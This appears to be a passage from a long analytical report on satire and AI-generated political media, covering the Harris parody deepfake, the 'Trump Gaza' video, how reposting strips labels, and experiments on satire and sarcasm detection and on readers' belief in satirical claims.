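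The Council on Foreign Relations' *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech’s Self-Regulation* (2024) used the case to question whether technology companies can regulate themselves. The case is good evidence that a platform can have the context and not use it, but weaker evidence of how X would treat an ordinary user, because its staff could penalise that user without contradicting their employer.

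Musk later promoted the kind of label his own post had lacked. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he shared an announcement of a "Manipulated Media" warning for posts that use fake or edited visuals "to trick people". That phrase makes the sharer's intent part of the test, but the announcement did not explain how X would determine that intent.

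### "Trump Gaza"

Seven months after the Harris video, Donald Trump posted a clip that its makers called satire but that had no parody label to begin with. Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, who help run a production company in Los Angeles, made it in February 2025 while trying out an AI tool called Arcana. Trump had just proposed moving Palestinians out of Gaza and turning it into a "Riviera of the Middle East". The video shows Gaza as a gaudy resort, with bearded dancers in bikinis, dollar bills raining on children and a giant golden statue of Trump.

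According to Fortune (2025), Avital told the BBC that the pair first showed the video to friends, who all understood it as satire. Vromen then put it on Instagram, but took it down after about three hours because some brands "didn't understand, again, the context", he says in NBC10 Boston's *‘Trump Gaza' AI video creators say they don't want to be the president's ‘propaganda machine'*, an interview by NBC News. On 26 February Trump posted it without a caption on Instagram and on Truth Social, the platform run by his media company.

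Avital has described his purpose consistently. In Reuters' *'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video* (2025), he says that he intended satire, and The Jerusalem Post reports that he called Trump's plan a "megalomaniac idea". Vromen, however, told NBC that the plan was one of the few forward-thinking proposals for the region and that the video had "mixed intentions". He described it as partly a reaction to startling news and partly a suggestion that "maybe there is a vision behind it".

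The comedian in the pothole example had one purpose, but the two people who made this video disagreed about its target. Under Declercq's definition, which requires moral opposition, the video would probably count as satire as Avital describes it, but not as Vromen does. Both men gave their explanations after the president had made the video famous, so their accounts may be tidier than their thinking was at the time.

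Few people could have taken the video for footage of a real place, but viewers could easily have mistaken its mockery of the plan for an advertisement. It looked like one when Trump posted it, and he may well have meant it that way. Viewers who read it as an advertisement may have understood Trump correctly, but they would have misunderstood at least one of the video's makers. This error is closer to Poe's original problem, which concerned opinions, than to the question of whether Harris spoke certain words. An "AI-generated" label would have been accurate but would not have helped viewers recognize the joke.

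The platforms also had much less information than X had. The makers do not know how the video reached Trump. Vromen had sent an early version to the actor Mel Gibson, who denied passing it to the president. NBC found several pro-Israel accounts that shared the video after its few hours on Instagram, but it had gained little attention before Trump posted it. "Here there was no context," Avital said. Any context had been in private exchanges between friends, which neither Truth Social nor Instagram's moderators could be expected to find.

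### How copying removes context

A label can disappear without anyone wanting to deceive. Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2026), in *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots*, identify six reasons for posting a picture of someone else's post:

- to carry it to another platform;
- to keep evidence in case the author deletes it;
- to combine several posts;
- to make a joke, sometimes with a post that never existed;
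- to add highlights or comments;
- to discuss a post without giving its author extra views or a notification.

The study's categories come from examples, many about Taylor Swift or pineapple on pizza. It explains why people take screenshots but doesn't measure how often each reason applies.

Platforms encourage some of this copying. When Zaki and colleagues pasted a link to an X post into Facebook, it showed little more than a web address, while the same link on X displayed the post's text and image. They think Facebook does this to discourage sharing across platforms. A user who wants friends on Facebook to see the post will therefore take a screenshot, which drops the link, the replies and any later correction. A screenshot also doesn't notify the original author, so satirists may never learn that strangers are taking their joke seriously and can't step in to explain it.

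Different ways of copying lose different things, as the table shows for a video with a parody caption.

| How someone copies the video | Does the caption survive? | Does the link to the original survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own repost button | Yes | Yes |
| A link pasted into another platform | Only if the preview shows it | Yes |
| A screenshot of the post | Yes, unless the sharer crops it out | No |
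| A downloaded file in a new post | Only if the sharer adds it again | No |

Video parody is especially likely to lose its label when reposted, because people usually move a video to another service by downloading it, and the download leaves out the caption. A downloaded copy of Kohls's video plays in full but lacks the word "PARODY" from his post. A screenshot of the post would have kept the word but reduced the video to a still image.

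Some joke screenshots show posts that never existed, so a platform can't recover their context by finding the original. During a worldwide Microsoft outage in July 2024, a screenshot of a fake Southwest Airlines post circulated. Readers who had followed the discussion of the airline's old computer systems could see the joke, but others could take the post as real. Zaki and colleagues searched the live web and web archives for a fake Elon Musk post and found no sign of it. That is good evidence of fabrication, but such searches take time, and archives miss some real posts that their authors have deleted.

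Reposting also makes the sharer's intent harder to read. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) applies costly signalling theory, which holds that signals stay reliable when dishonest ones are difficult or risky to send. Some sparrows, for example, have markings that signal dominance, and other birds attack those whose markings mislead. Similarly, people who lie risk their reputations. Marsili argues that reposting takes almost no effort and reduces this risk. Nobody has settled whether a repost expresses agreement or merely passes something along, so the reposter can disown the content later. When an interviewer challenged Trump over false crime statistics he had shared, he replied, "All it was is a retweet. It wasn't from me."

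Marsili's chapter is a philosophical argument that draws on other people's experiments, and it doesn't establish how many reposters exploit this ambiguity. But it identifies a weakness in the claim that platforms can see the sharer's intent. Platforms can see a post's caption, but it may be empty, as Trump's was, or just three words and an emoji, like Musk's, which could mean that he admired the joke, agreed with its message or both. Captions that show intent as clearly as the volunteer's "He finally admits it" are unusual.

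### Labels and records attached to the file

A reposted video can lose the platform's label as easily as its creator's caption. YouTube's notice on the Harris parody was on the video's YouTube page, so Musk's copy on X had none. Even on YouTube, Indicator reports, viewers saw the notice only if they clicked "more" in the video's description, although YouTube had promised a prominent label on AI-made videos about sensitive topics such as elections.

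Records stored inside the file, such as signed C2PA records, are more likely to stay with it, unless the platform's processing invalidates them. A screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without the record. Invisible watermarks in the picture or sound may survive some of this copying, depending on their design. The Harris video lost its label when it was reposted from one platform to another, but one case is not enough to estimate how often labels and records survive.

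X still relies partly on such traces. The Source's *X Introduces Penalties for Creators Posting Misleading AI War ‘Content’* (2026) describes a plan to suspend creators from X's revenue-sharing programme if they post AI-made war videos without disclosure. X plans to identify these creators using metadata, other signs of AI tools, and Community Notes. This may catch careless posters, but others could remove the metadata in a minute by re-recording the video.

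A record that survives intact could show that software had generated Harris's voice. But a parodist and a forger who used the same software would have the same record, so it wouldn't show whether either of them was joking.

### Tracing a copy to its original

Before the Harris video, X had tools for matching copies of the same image or video. Contributors to Community Notes can specify that a note is about a video and not just one post, and X then shows the note on other posts with a matching video, according to Social Media Today. X built a similar feature for images. Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* quotes the company as saying it intended the system "to err on the side of precision", which meant it would miss some copies that a person would see as a match.

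The results were patchy. ProPublica reviewed 2,000 posts on X that made debunked claims about the Israel–Hamas war and found no note on about 80% of them. Some misleading images and videos had a note on one post but not on others, even though X had announced better matching during the period. Notes typically took hours to appear. Most of these posts were not satire, but the matching task is the same.

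The Harris video should have been easy to match. Both posts were on X, eight hours apart, and ABC10 describes Musk's video as the same one Kohls had posted. In principle, X could have matched them when Musk posted, before anyone had watched his copy, and added a line to show that Mr Reagan had posted the video earlier under the title "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". Nobody would have had to judge Musk's intent or reach a consensus. The feature X had built could not do this because it copied notes that contributors had already agreed on, and they had agreed on none here.

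Automatically adding a maker's caption to reposts would also create problems. The first person to upload a video is not always the person who made it. A politician's supporter could post genuine, damaging footage with "parody" in the title, and the platform would then attach that word to every later copy. The platform would have to present the caption as the first poster's description, not its own judgment, and some viewers would miss the distinction.

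Loose matching would also be risky. Kohls reused much of the real advert's footage and changed the meaning mainly through the sound. A system that compared only the pictures might match his video to the campaign's and label Harris's genuine advert a parody. X's preference for precise matching therefore makes sense, although it can miss clips that have been cropped or re-edited.

Matching works best within one service. To match jokes across services, companies would have to agree on which uploads to include and whose description to trust. Matching would have helped little with "Trump Gaza". Vromen's upload was on Instagram for three hours, three weeks before Trump's post, and Instagram might have been able to match the two if it had kept a fingerprint. A match would have shown who posted the video first, but not that one of its makers was mocking the plan while the other partly liked it.

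## Experiments on detecting irony and satire with and without context

When a clip has no caption and no original to match it to, its content is the only evidence of satirical intent. Generators and platforms can both examine that content, so tests on content alone can't show which of them judges better. To compare them, researchers have to add information about authors, audiences or conversations and measure how much it helps. Most such experiments concern sarcasm on Twitter, which overlaps only partly with political satire.

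### Telling satire from factual news

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well recent language models detect satire with little context. The researchers started with 13,873 sentences from satirical and ordinary Romanian news outlets, each labelled by people as satirical or factual. They then used software to translate parts of the sentences into English, German, French or Italian, because many Romanians abroad mix languages in this way. Each model had to classify single sentences, and most tests gave it no labelled examples to learn from.

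The researchers report F-scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the sentences a model calls satire that really are satire. Recall is the share of the satirical sentences that it catches. The F-score is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which is low if either measure is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F-score for satire and the F-score for factual sentences. If half the sentences are satirical, a model that calls everything satire gets a macro-F1 of only 33%.

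The table gives macro-F1 for five of the models without extra training. The last two columns are error rates on the plain Romanian sentences.

| Model | Plain Romanian | Mixed languages | Human-checked mixed set | Factual sentences called satire | Satire called factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3% | 69.5% | 59.6% | 28.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2% | 68.1% | 61.8% | 37.5% | 19.7% |
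| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1% | 67.0% | 58.1% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.3% | 56.0% | 50.4% | 50.6% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9% | 37.0% | 36.1% | 76.3% | 4.2% |

The best models scored about 68% to 70% on the mixed sentences. Mixing languages lowered their scores by only a point or two, so it does not explain why they did so poorly. A more likely reason is that the models saw one sentence at a time. In one factual sentence, a man says his wife fell ill and he took her to hospital. In one satirical sentence, someone with a prepaid card says they got more internet whenever they used theirs up. A reader could not tell from these sentences alone which one was satirical. Other sentences are easier to classify, such as a satirical one in which an excavator falls into magma.

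The benchmark also replaces the names of people, places and organisations with generic tags. This stops a model from learning that certain politicians usually appear in jokes, but it hides who is supposed to be speaking. "The city will register its potholes as wetlands" is much easier to recognise as satire if the reader knows that a mayor supposedly said it. The same models would therefore probably score higher on whole articles with the names left in.

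In judging satire, the kind of error matters as much as the overall score. GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Luna scored within about three points of each other on plain Romanian. But GPT-5 mini missed satire about as often as it mistook factual sentences for satire, while GPT-6 Luna missed little satire and called nearly half the factual sentences satirical. The older Gemma 3 called 98% of factual sentences satirical when software had swapped words at random.

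The benchmark contains no deceptive sentences, so neither error is quite the same as wrongful restriction or missed deception. But a judge who mistakes satire for sincere claims may wrongly restrict it, and one who sees satire everywhere would probably also excuse deceptive claims, since deceivers write them to look factual.

These error rates would be more troublesome outside a test. If 50 of every 1,000 sentences in a news feed were satirical, GPT-6 Luna would catch 45 of them but also label 443 factual sentences as satire, so only 9% of the sentences it flagged would be satirical. GPT-5 mini would catch 36 and wrongly flag 268, so 12% of its flagged sentences would be satirical.

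Smădu and colleagues also had people check some of the mixed sentences and discard the unnatural ones, which left 391. On these, OpenAI's larger models did no better than the small ones. GPT-5 scored 61.1%, GPT-6.1 Sol 59.1% and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%. Smădu and colleagues think the better models were partly reacting to patterns in the artificial sentences, which would explain why their scores fell on the checked set. But all 391 sentences are variants of the same 50 originals, and some models did almost as badly on those originals before any mixing. GPT-5 mini scored 60.1% on them and Gemma 4 31B 63.1%. The 50 originals may just have been hard, and they are too few to rank the models.

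Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference to the best ones, but training Gemma 4 31B on labelled sentences from the same collection raised its score from 68.1% to 77.5% on the mixed sentences and from 61.8% to 72.6% on the checked ones. The sentences therefore contain useful information that the model missed before this training, although some of it may be about how these particular outlets write.

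### Telling satire from deception

A rule against deceptive media has to separate satire from falsehoods meant to mislead, which is a different task from separating satire from real news. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, tested this on 20,000 Reddit post titles from the larger Fakeddit dataset. Half were labeled "satire/parody". The other half, which the researchers treated as fake news, were split equally between "misleading" and "manipulated" content. They trained ten fairly small language models on some of the titles and tested them on others.

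The best model, MiniLM, classified 87.58% of titles correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It is small enough for a platform to run cheaply on every post. But the test had equal numbers of satirical and fake titles. If only 20 in 1,000 titles were deceptive, and the model had the same error rate on both kinds, a platform relying on it would catch about 18 of the deceptive titles and wrongly restrict about 122 satirical ones.

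The labels are also a questionable record of intent. "Manipulated" means that someone edited the picture, which people do for fun as well as to deceive. The models saw only the titles, so they could not have detected a misleading picture with an innocent title. The result shows that small models can learn to sort these titles into these categories, but it doesn't show that they can distinguish jokes from attempts to deceive.

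A classifier can also score well by recognising where a text came from. If researchers train one on articles from *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper, and reports from a news agency, it can learn to tell them apart by headline style, length and stock phrases rather than by the jokes. It will then do well on new articles from the same two sources but may fail on a comedian whose work was not in the training data.

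According to Smădu and colleagues, McHardy and colleagues (2019) found that satire detectors relied on superficial signs of the source instead of features of satire. McHardy and colleagues proposed adversarial training as a remedy. One part of the system predicts the source from the model's internal representation of the text, and training pushes the model towards representations that make this prediction fail, so that it has to detect satire without relying on the source.

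An earlier dataset, closer to the subject of fabricated political media, had a similar problem. Golbeck and colleagues (2018) collected 283 fake and 203 satirical articles about politics. Chhetri and colleagues report that classifiers usually reached accuracies between the mid-70s and the low 80s on it. But according to *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026), text-only classifiers trained on data like this learned stylistic shortcuts rather than the content of the joke.

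WISE could have the same weakness. Chhetri and colleagues kept the two classes balanced when they split the titles into training and test sets, but they do not mention keeping posts from the same Reddit forum together. A model could therefore have learned patterns specific to a forum in training and then been tested on posts from that forum. The Romanian benchmark is less vulnerable to this problem because people labelled each sentence separately and the researchers removed the names.

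Recognising the source can help a classifier identify reposted satire. If someone copies an *Onion* article without its masthead, a classifier that knows the publication's style can still work out where it came from. But this would not help an amateur with no established style, and a deceiver could imitate a satirical publication to get the same treatment. A fair test of whether a model recognises satire would train it on some sources and test it on others.

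### Explaining the joke

Recent models do much better when they have a whole article and already know that it is satire. Gupta and colleagues collected 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from *The Betoota Advocate*, an Australian equivalent. They let models search the web, then asked them which real event, person or habit each article satirised and how the satire worked.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 of the Australian articles. Both models scored between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5 for identifying the target and at least 4.9 for explaining the joke. Four smaller models averaged 1.7 to 2.3 for identifying the target, often because they repeated an article's invented events as if they had happened.

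Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave all these scores. Three people checked 50 of them, all for answers from one of the smaller models. They agreed well about the targets and poorly about the explanations, so the near-perfect explanation scores deserve less trust. The experiment also included no sincere articles, so it cannot show whether a model that expects satire would find a joke in an ordinary report.

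Even so, the experiment weakens one version of the claim that models lack context. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol mostly answered without searching, so their training had already covered enough about Australian life for them to identify what the articles were mocking. This background knowledge is different from information about who posted an item or what the caption said. Platforms have no special access to it, and a generator built on a capable model may have more of it than a hurried human reviewer.

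When a user says that a clip is for satire, a generator might use this ability to check whether the script has a recognisable target and something absurd in it. The wetlands announcement has both, while a plausible confession to taking bribes has a target but nothing absurd. The check would miss deadpan satire, and a deceiver could add an absurd line and cut it afterwards. Gupta and colleagues did not test this use.

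Images have been harder, at least for earlier models. According to Gupta and colleagues, Nandy and colleagues (2024) found that models that read both pictures and text scored below 60% when explaining satirical memes. Li and colleagues (2020) were better at detecting satirical news when they combined the headline with the picture than when they used either alone. Both results predate the models in the October 2026 benchmark, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. They also concern still images, so they don't cover cases like the altered Harris advert, where much of the footage was real and the satire was in a cloned voice.

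### What information about the author adds

Wallace and colleagues (2014) used Reddit posts in their paper *Humans require context to infer ironic intent (so computers probably do, too)*. Bamman and Smith cite them for the finding that people need to see a post's surroundings, such as its thread, to judge its tone. The title's claim about computers is an inference, as the word "probably" indicates.

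A year later, Bamman and Smith tested the inference on Twitter, using their 19,534 tweets, half of them tagged as sarcastic. They removed the tags and trained a logistic regression model, which gives each piece of evidence a weight and adds up the weights to estimate a probability. They tested it on tweets by authors who were not in the training data, so it could not succeed by memorising individual people.

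They then varied what the model could use:

| Information available to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guessing the commoner class in the training data) | 47.4% |
| The tweet | 75.4% |
| The tweet and the message it replied to | 77.3% |
| The tweet and information about the audience | 79.0% |
| The tweet and information about the author | 84.9% |
| All of these | 85.1% |

In this study, "audience" means the person the tweet replied to. Information about the audience covered that person's past tweets and profile and how often they had been in contact with the tweet's author. Information about the author included the topics and mood of past tweets, the words that set the author apart from other users, and profile details such as follower count.

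Every kind of context helped, but information about the author helped most, cutting the error rate from about 25% to 15%. Once the model had that information, the other context added almost nothing. Platforms have all this information, which generators usually lack, so the result seems to strongly support leaving satire to platforms.

Bamman and Smith's result is much less convincing because of how they chose their tweets. All of the sarcastic tweets, and none of the others, came from people who had used a sarcasm tag. A model that could perfectly identify people who use the tag would therefore score 100% even if it could not detect sarcasm.

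Suppose one such person posts 100 tweets, of which five are sarcastic and tagged. A model that judges only by the author has to give the same answer for all 100. If it calls them all sarcastic, it is wrong about 95. But this dataset leaves out the 95 sincere tweets, so the model would be right every time about that author.

One of Bamman and Smith's results suggests that their models partly learned to recognize sarcastic users rather than sarcastic tweets. A model given only the 100 most characteristic words from each author's past tweets, without the tweet it was judging, was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model given the tweet. Past tweets may show that someone is often sarcastic, but not which of that person's tweets are sarcastic. Other useful signs included being male, being in a US time zone and having the word "sarcasm" in a profile, all of which would be the same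 for everything a user wrote.

Including the message that a tweet replied to produced a gain of 1.9 percentage points. This gain is harder to explain away, because someone else wrote that message and it changes from one reply to the next. It may still partly reflect the different conversations that the two groups of users joined. A better test would use sarcastic and sincere tweets by the same people, so that knowing the author would not reveal whether a tweet was sarcastic.

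The study supports the more limited claim that past posts help identify accounts that often joke. This helps a platform judge the comedian's own post about the wetlands. It helps less when she sincerely announces that she is running for the city council, and it could mislead a platform about an account that posts jokes for a year to prepare for one deception.

### Sarcasm that authors intend and sarcasm that readers see

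The studies so far differ in who labelled the text. Annotators labelled the Romanian sentences, so those labels record how a few readers understood them, while Bamman and Smith's labels came from the writers themselves. Oprea and Magdy (2019) found in *iSarcasm* that the two kinds of label can disagree badly, based on an older Twitter dataset.

Riloff and colleagues (2013) built that dataset from 1,600 tweets with sarcasm tags and 1,600 without. They removed the tags and asked annotators which tweets were sarcastic. Of the 1,832 tweets that Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve, 831 had originally had a tag, and the annotators had labelled 486 of those (58%) as not sarcastic. Some may not have been, since a person can use the tag to complain about sarcasm. But many of the people who wrote them probably meant to be sarcastic, and their tweets looked sincere without the tag. A parody video can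 look sincere in the same way when it loses its caption.

The difference affects how useful an author's history appears to be. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) built some models that saw only an author's earlier tweets and others that also saw the tweet in question. They tested both on 27,177 tweets labelled using the authors' tags, and on 701 of Riloff and colleagues' tweets labelled by annotators. The table gives the best F-score for each kind of model.

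| Information available to the model | Labels from authors' tags | Labels from annotators |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 0.863 | 0.711 |
| The author's earlier tweets only | 0.922 | 0.546 |
| Both | 0.934 | 0.739 |

With the authors' labels, history alone beat a model that read the tweet, but it did much worse with the annotators' labels. When Oprea and Magdy relabelled the 701 tweets according to their tags, the best score from history alone rose from 0.546 to 0.827, although the tweets and histories were the same. They concluded that an author's history seems to predict what the author intends, not what other people perceive.

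That conclusion is plausible, but the jump in scores is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Relabelling also raised the number of tweets counted as sarcastic from 192 to 407, and a larger share of sarcastic tweets makes a high F-score easier to get. If the scores are for the sarcastic class, as is usual, calling every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.43 with the first set of labels and 0.73 with the second. Much of the rise can therefore be explained without any insight into intent. The test set also had only 62 tweets.

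That objection doesn't apply to the result for the larger dataset, where labeling everything sarcastic would score only about 0.72. But the model scored 0.922 without the tweet's text, so, as with Bamman and Smith's 81.2%, it may have learned who uses the tags.

For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to supply one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones from their own accounts, rather than relying on tags to identify sarcasm. Users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it in a sincere form. A linguist checked the answers and threw out unclear ones, which left 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others, none with a sarcasm tag. This is about as direct a record of intent as researchers can get, although it depends on people remembering honestly what they meant.

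Three annotators then labelled each tweet in the test portion, and the majority decided its label. The table compares these labels with what the authors had said.

| | Annotators said sarcastic | Annotators said not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

Oprea and Magdy's annotators missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. Their F-score was 0.616. Their accuracy was 83%, but calling every tweet sincere would have given 81%. The annotators agreed only modestly with one another, even though the researchers had matched them by gender and country to reduce cultural differences.

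Oprea and Magdy report that Joshi and colleagues (2016) asked Indian linguists to label tweets that Americans had already labelled. The Indian and American annotators disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did. A platform that sends posts to reviewers in another country may therefore get different verdicts on the same joke.

Oprea and Magdy also tested seven detection models on the text of the tweets. Some had reached F-scores as high as 0.874 on older datasets. On these tweets, the best model scored 0.364, barely above the 0.32 from labeling every tweet sarcastic. It caught 79% of the sarcastic tweets but labeled about two-thirds of all the tweets sarcastic. These models are much weaker than current ones, so 0.364 doesn't indicate how a recent language model would score. The drop from the older datasets is more informative because it suggests that the high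 scores there depended heavily on how researchers had chosen the tweets.

*iSarcasm* would also allow a fairer test of whether an author's history helps a model detect sarcasm. Each person supplied both sarcastic and non-sarcastic tweets, so a model could not label a tweet just by knowing who wrote it and would have to use the history to interpret that tweet. Oprea and Magdy did not run this test in *iSarcasm* and tested only models that read the text.

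### What sarcasm can show about political satire

Some of these findings should carry over to fabricated political media. If careful readers cannot recover an author's intent from the text of a tweet, there is little reason to expect them to recover it reliably from every unlabelled clip. Agreement with annotators also does not show that a judge can identify what makers meant. When a company says its system detects satire with 90% accuracy, the figure could measure agreement with makers, with reviewers or with the categories of the sites the examples came from.

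The scores themselves do not carry over to the mayor clip. A sarcastic tweet usually expresses an opinion in a sentence or two, whereas the clip shows an event that a platform can check. Viewers can also use the voice, the setting and the mayor's known views as clues. For these reasons, political satire could be easier to recognise than sarcasm, but it could also be harder when the joke depends on local knowledge or when a realistic voice makes an unlikely statement more believable.

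The sarcasm datasets also lack deceptive examples, because the people who wrote the tweets were being either sarcastic or sincere and had no reason to trick a model. Someone who wants a fake confession to pass as satire can learn which features a detector relies on and include them. Accuracy on tweets that people wrote for their friends is weak evidence of how well a detector would handle such attempts.

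The most serious gap in these experiments is that they left out reposts. Bamman and Smith excluded retweets, and *iSarcasm* accepted only people's own tweets, so each poster's history was evidence of what the tweet's author meant. For Musk's copy of the Harris advert, a model of this kind would have used Musk's earlier posts. Those might have helped it infer what Musk meant, but they could not have shown what Kohls, who made the video, meant. To use Kohls's history, X would first have had to trace the video to him.

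The context experiments date from 2015 and 2019, which adds to the uncertainty. A current language model might gain more from a thread or an account's history because it can interpret them better, or less because it gets more from the text itself. The measured gains therefore do not establish how much a platform's extra information would improve a modern detector.

Developers who doubt that a system can recognise irony can have it warn users to be cautious. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a tool that estimates how likely a text is to be misinformation that could spread widely. A language model also scores the text for irony, because irony can make this estimate unreliable. A high irony score leaves the estimate unchanged but raises a separate "caution index", so users know to treat the result with more care.

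This is a design choice, and Spitale and Germani do not claim it proves that the tool recognises irony well. A platform could use such a warning to send the volunteer's copy of the mayor clip to a human reviewer, who could then look for the original.

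## Experiments on readers and satire labels

Models and annotators often misjudge irony, but that doesn't show how many ordinary readers believe a satirical claim. Researchers can ask readers, although the answers depend heavily on the claim's wording.

### How often people believe satirical claims

In 2019 R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, surveyed the same panel of Americans every two weeks for six months. The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,204 people, and between 801 and 908 of them answered each later round. For each round, the researchers picked ten false political stories with the most likes, shares and comments on Facebook. They restated each story's main claim in a sentence and asked the panel whether it was true. Of the 120 false claims, 48 came from satirical sites.

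Ohio State University's *Too many people think satirical news is real* reported early results that August, counting people as believers only if they called a claim "definitely true". *The Babylon Bee*, a conservative satirical site, supplied 23 of the claims, and at least 15% of Republicans were certain of each of eight of these. Democrats believed the nine claims from *The Onion* more often than Republicans did. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

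*Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023) reports that, on average, 7% of participants called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for false claims from other sources. The figure for individual satirical claims ranged from under 3% to about 16%, and belief differed by party much more for some claims than for others.

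| Claim, as participants read it (shortened) | Satirical source | Democrats certain it was true | Republicans certain it was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative Ilhan Omar said that being Jewish is inherently hostile | *The Babylon Bee* | 6.9% | 20.2% |
| A 12-year-old abuse victim in Alabama said she was too busy to be a mother | *The Onion* | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| An Alabama state senator proposed compulsory vasectomies for unmarried men | *Alternatively Facts* | 7.4% | 5.9% |

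Some of these people were probably not sincere. In a survey after the 2020 election, the researchers included false claims they had invented. About 4% of participants still called them "definitely true", which the researchers attribute to people backing any claim that suits their party. If the same 4% applied in 2019, the share of people who were sincerely certain that the average satirical claim was true would be closer to 3%.

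But "definitely true" is a strict test. Participants rated satirical claims from 1 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), and the average was 2.35. If only 7% chose 4, at least roughly a fifth must have chosen 3 to produce that average. More than a quarter of answers therefore leaned towards true, though many of those people may have been guessing. The reported share of people who "fall for satire" could be 3% or over 25%, depending on which answers the researcher counts as belief.

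Despite the *Babylon Bee* results, the wider data don't suggest that Republicans are especially bad at spotting satire. Republicans believed more of the false claims overall, but the gap between the parties was smaller for satirical claims than for the rest. Much of the difference in the table probably reflects whom each joke was about.

### Whether the survey removed the joke

An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner (2019) objected that the researchers had reworded satirical headlines to remove the comedy and then blamed *The Babylon Bee* for deceiving people. It compared some of the survey's sentences with the originals. In one headline, CNN announced that God had allowed the Mueller report, on Russian interference in the 2016 election, to test the network's faith that Trump had colluded with Russia. The survey version said that the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper had called his belief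 in collusion unshakable. Another headline joked that the nation was awaiting an apology from the media. The survey version said that most Americans thought major media companies should apologise, a plausible claim about public opinion.

The objection is correct about the method. Poulsen and colleagues confirm that participants saw only the restated claims, without the source or the picture, and that none of the statements was meant to be funny. They also say their work is not about whether people recognise satire. The 2019 article was less careful. It concluded that members of both parties had failed to recognise *The Babylon Bee* as satire, but participants could not have recognised it because they were not told where the claims came from.

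Some respondents may also have called the Omar claim true without having come across it before, because it matched what they already thought of her. The survey therefore can't show how many of these beliefs began with a joke.

But many people also receive only a bare claim when someone repeats satire as news, which Poulsen and colleagues give as one advantage of their design. A resident who hears from a neighbour that the mayor will register potholes as wetlands doesn't see the comedy channel or the caption, or hear the deadpan delivery. The survey is weak evidence about the comedian's own viewers and better evidence about people who hear the claim secondhand.

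In the survey, people were also more likely to believe claims from stories with more Facebook engagement, and this relationship was stronger for satire. At lower engagement, participants believed satirical claims less than other false ones, but the difference disappeared at around 50,000 likes, shares and comments. Poulsen and colleagues can't say whether engagement affects belief or the reverse. Repetition may make a joke more believable, or people may share plausible jokes more. In either case, a platform could use engagement data, which a generator doesn't have, to choose which satirical posts to check first.

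### Knowing it is comedy and misreading the target

People can recognise a performance as comedy and still be wrong about what it means. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) studied viewers of *The Colbert Report*, in which the liberal comedian Stephen Colbert played a blustering conservative pundit. Their experiment had 332 participants, whom Columbia Journalism Review's *Opening Minds* describes as college students. Participants watched a three-minute clip from 2006, according to Pacific Standard's *The Truthiness of The Colbert Report*.

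*The Irony of Satire* reports that liberals and conservatives found Colbert about equally funny. Conservatives were more likely to say that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to say that he was using satire and did not mean his political statements seriously. More conservative participants were also more likely to think that Colbert disliked liberalism.

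Reporters took this to mean that conservatives hadn't noticed the joke. Heather LaMarre corrected them in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, saying conservatives understood Colbert was parodying a conservative but believed his real target was liberal thinking. The two accounts are consistent if these viewers saw the character as an act and the opinions as Colbert's own.

These viewers already knew they were watching satire, so a "satire" label would have given them no new information. A label could stop people from believing that a mayor made a speech he never made, but it wouldn't show whether the comedian was mocking the mayor or his critics. The viewers who took "Trump Gaza" for an advertisement may have made a similar mistake.

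The experiment is limited because participants saw only one clip, and Colbert's character was unusually ambiguous. The researchers also couldn't assign people their politics, so other differences between the two groups, such as how often they had watched the show, may explain some of the result. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that viewers are always either completely fooled or not fooled at all.

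### A flag that reports what the publisher says

Labels can help keep people from believing a false claim, but the wording seems to matter. *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (Garrett and Poulsen, 2019) compared three flags on inaccurate political posts: a notice that fact-checkers disputed the post, a similar warning from other users, and a notice that the publisher identified itself as a source of humour.

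Garrett and Poulsen ran their first experiment online in two waves, with 218 participants. The humour flag reduced both belief in the posts and willingness to share them, especially among people already inclined to believe them. They found no evidence that the other two flags helped. Participants who saw the humour flag also reacted less defensively and thought better of the flagging system. In a second experiment, with 610 people, Garrett and Poulsen replicated the results and made a preliminary attempt to find out why the flag worked.

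The evidence that the humour flag worked is stronger than the evidence that the other flags failed, because a sample of 218 split among several conditions could easily have missed a modest benefit. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, cite a large body of research in which fact-checkers' labels generally reduced belief in false content, even among people who tended to think the labels were biased.

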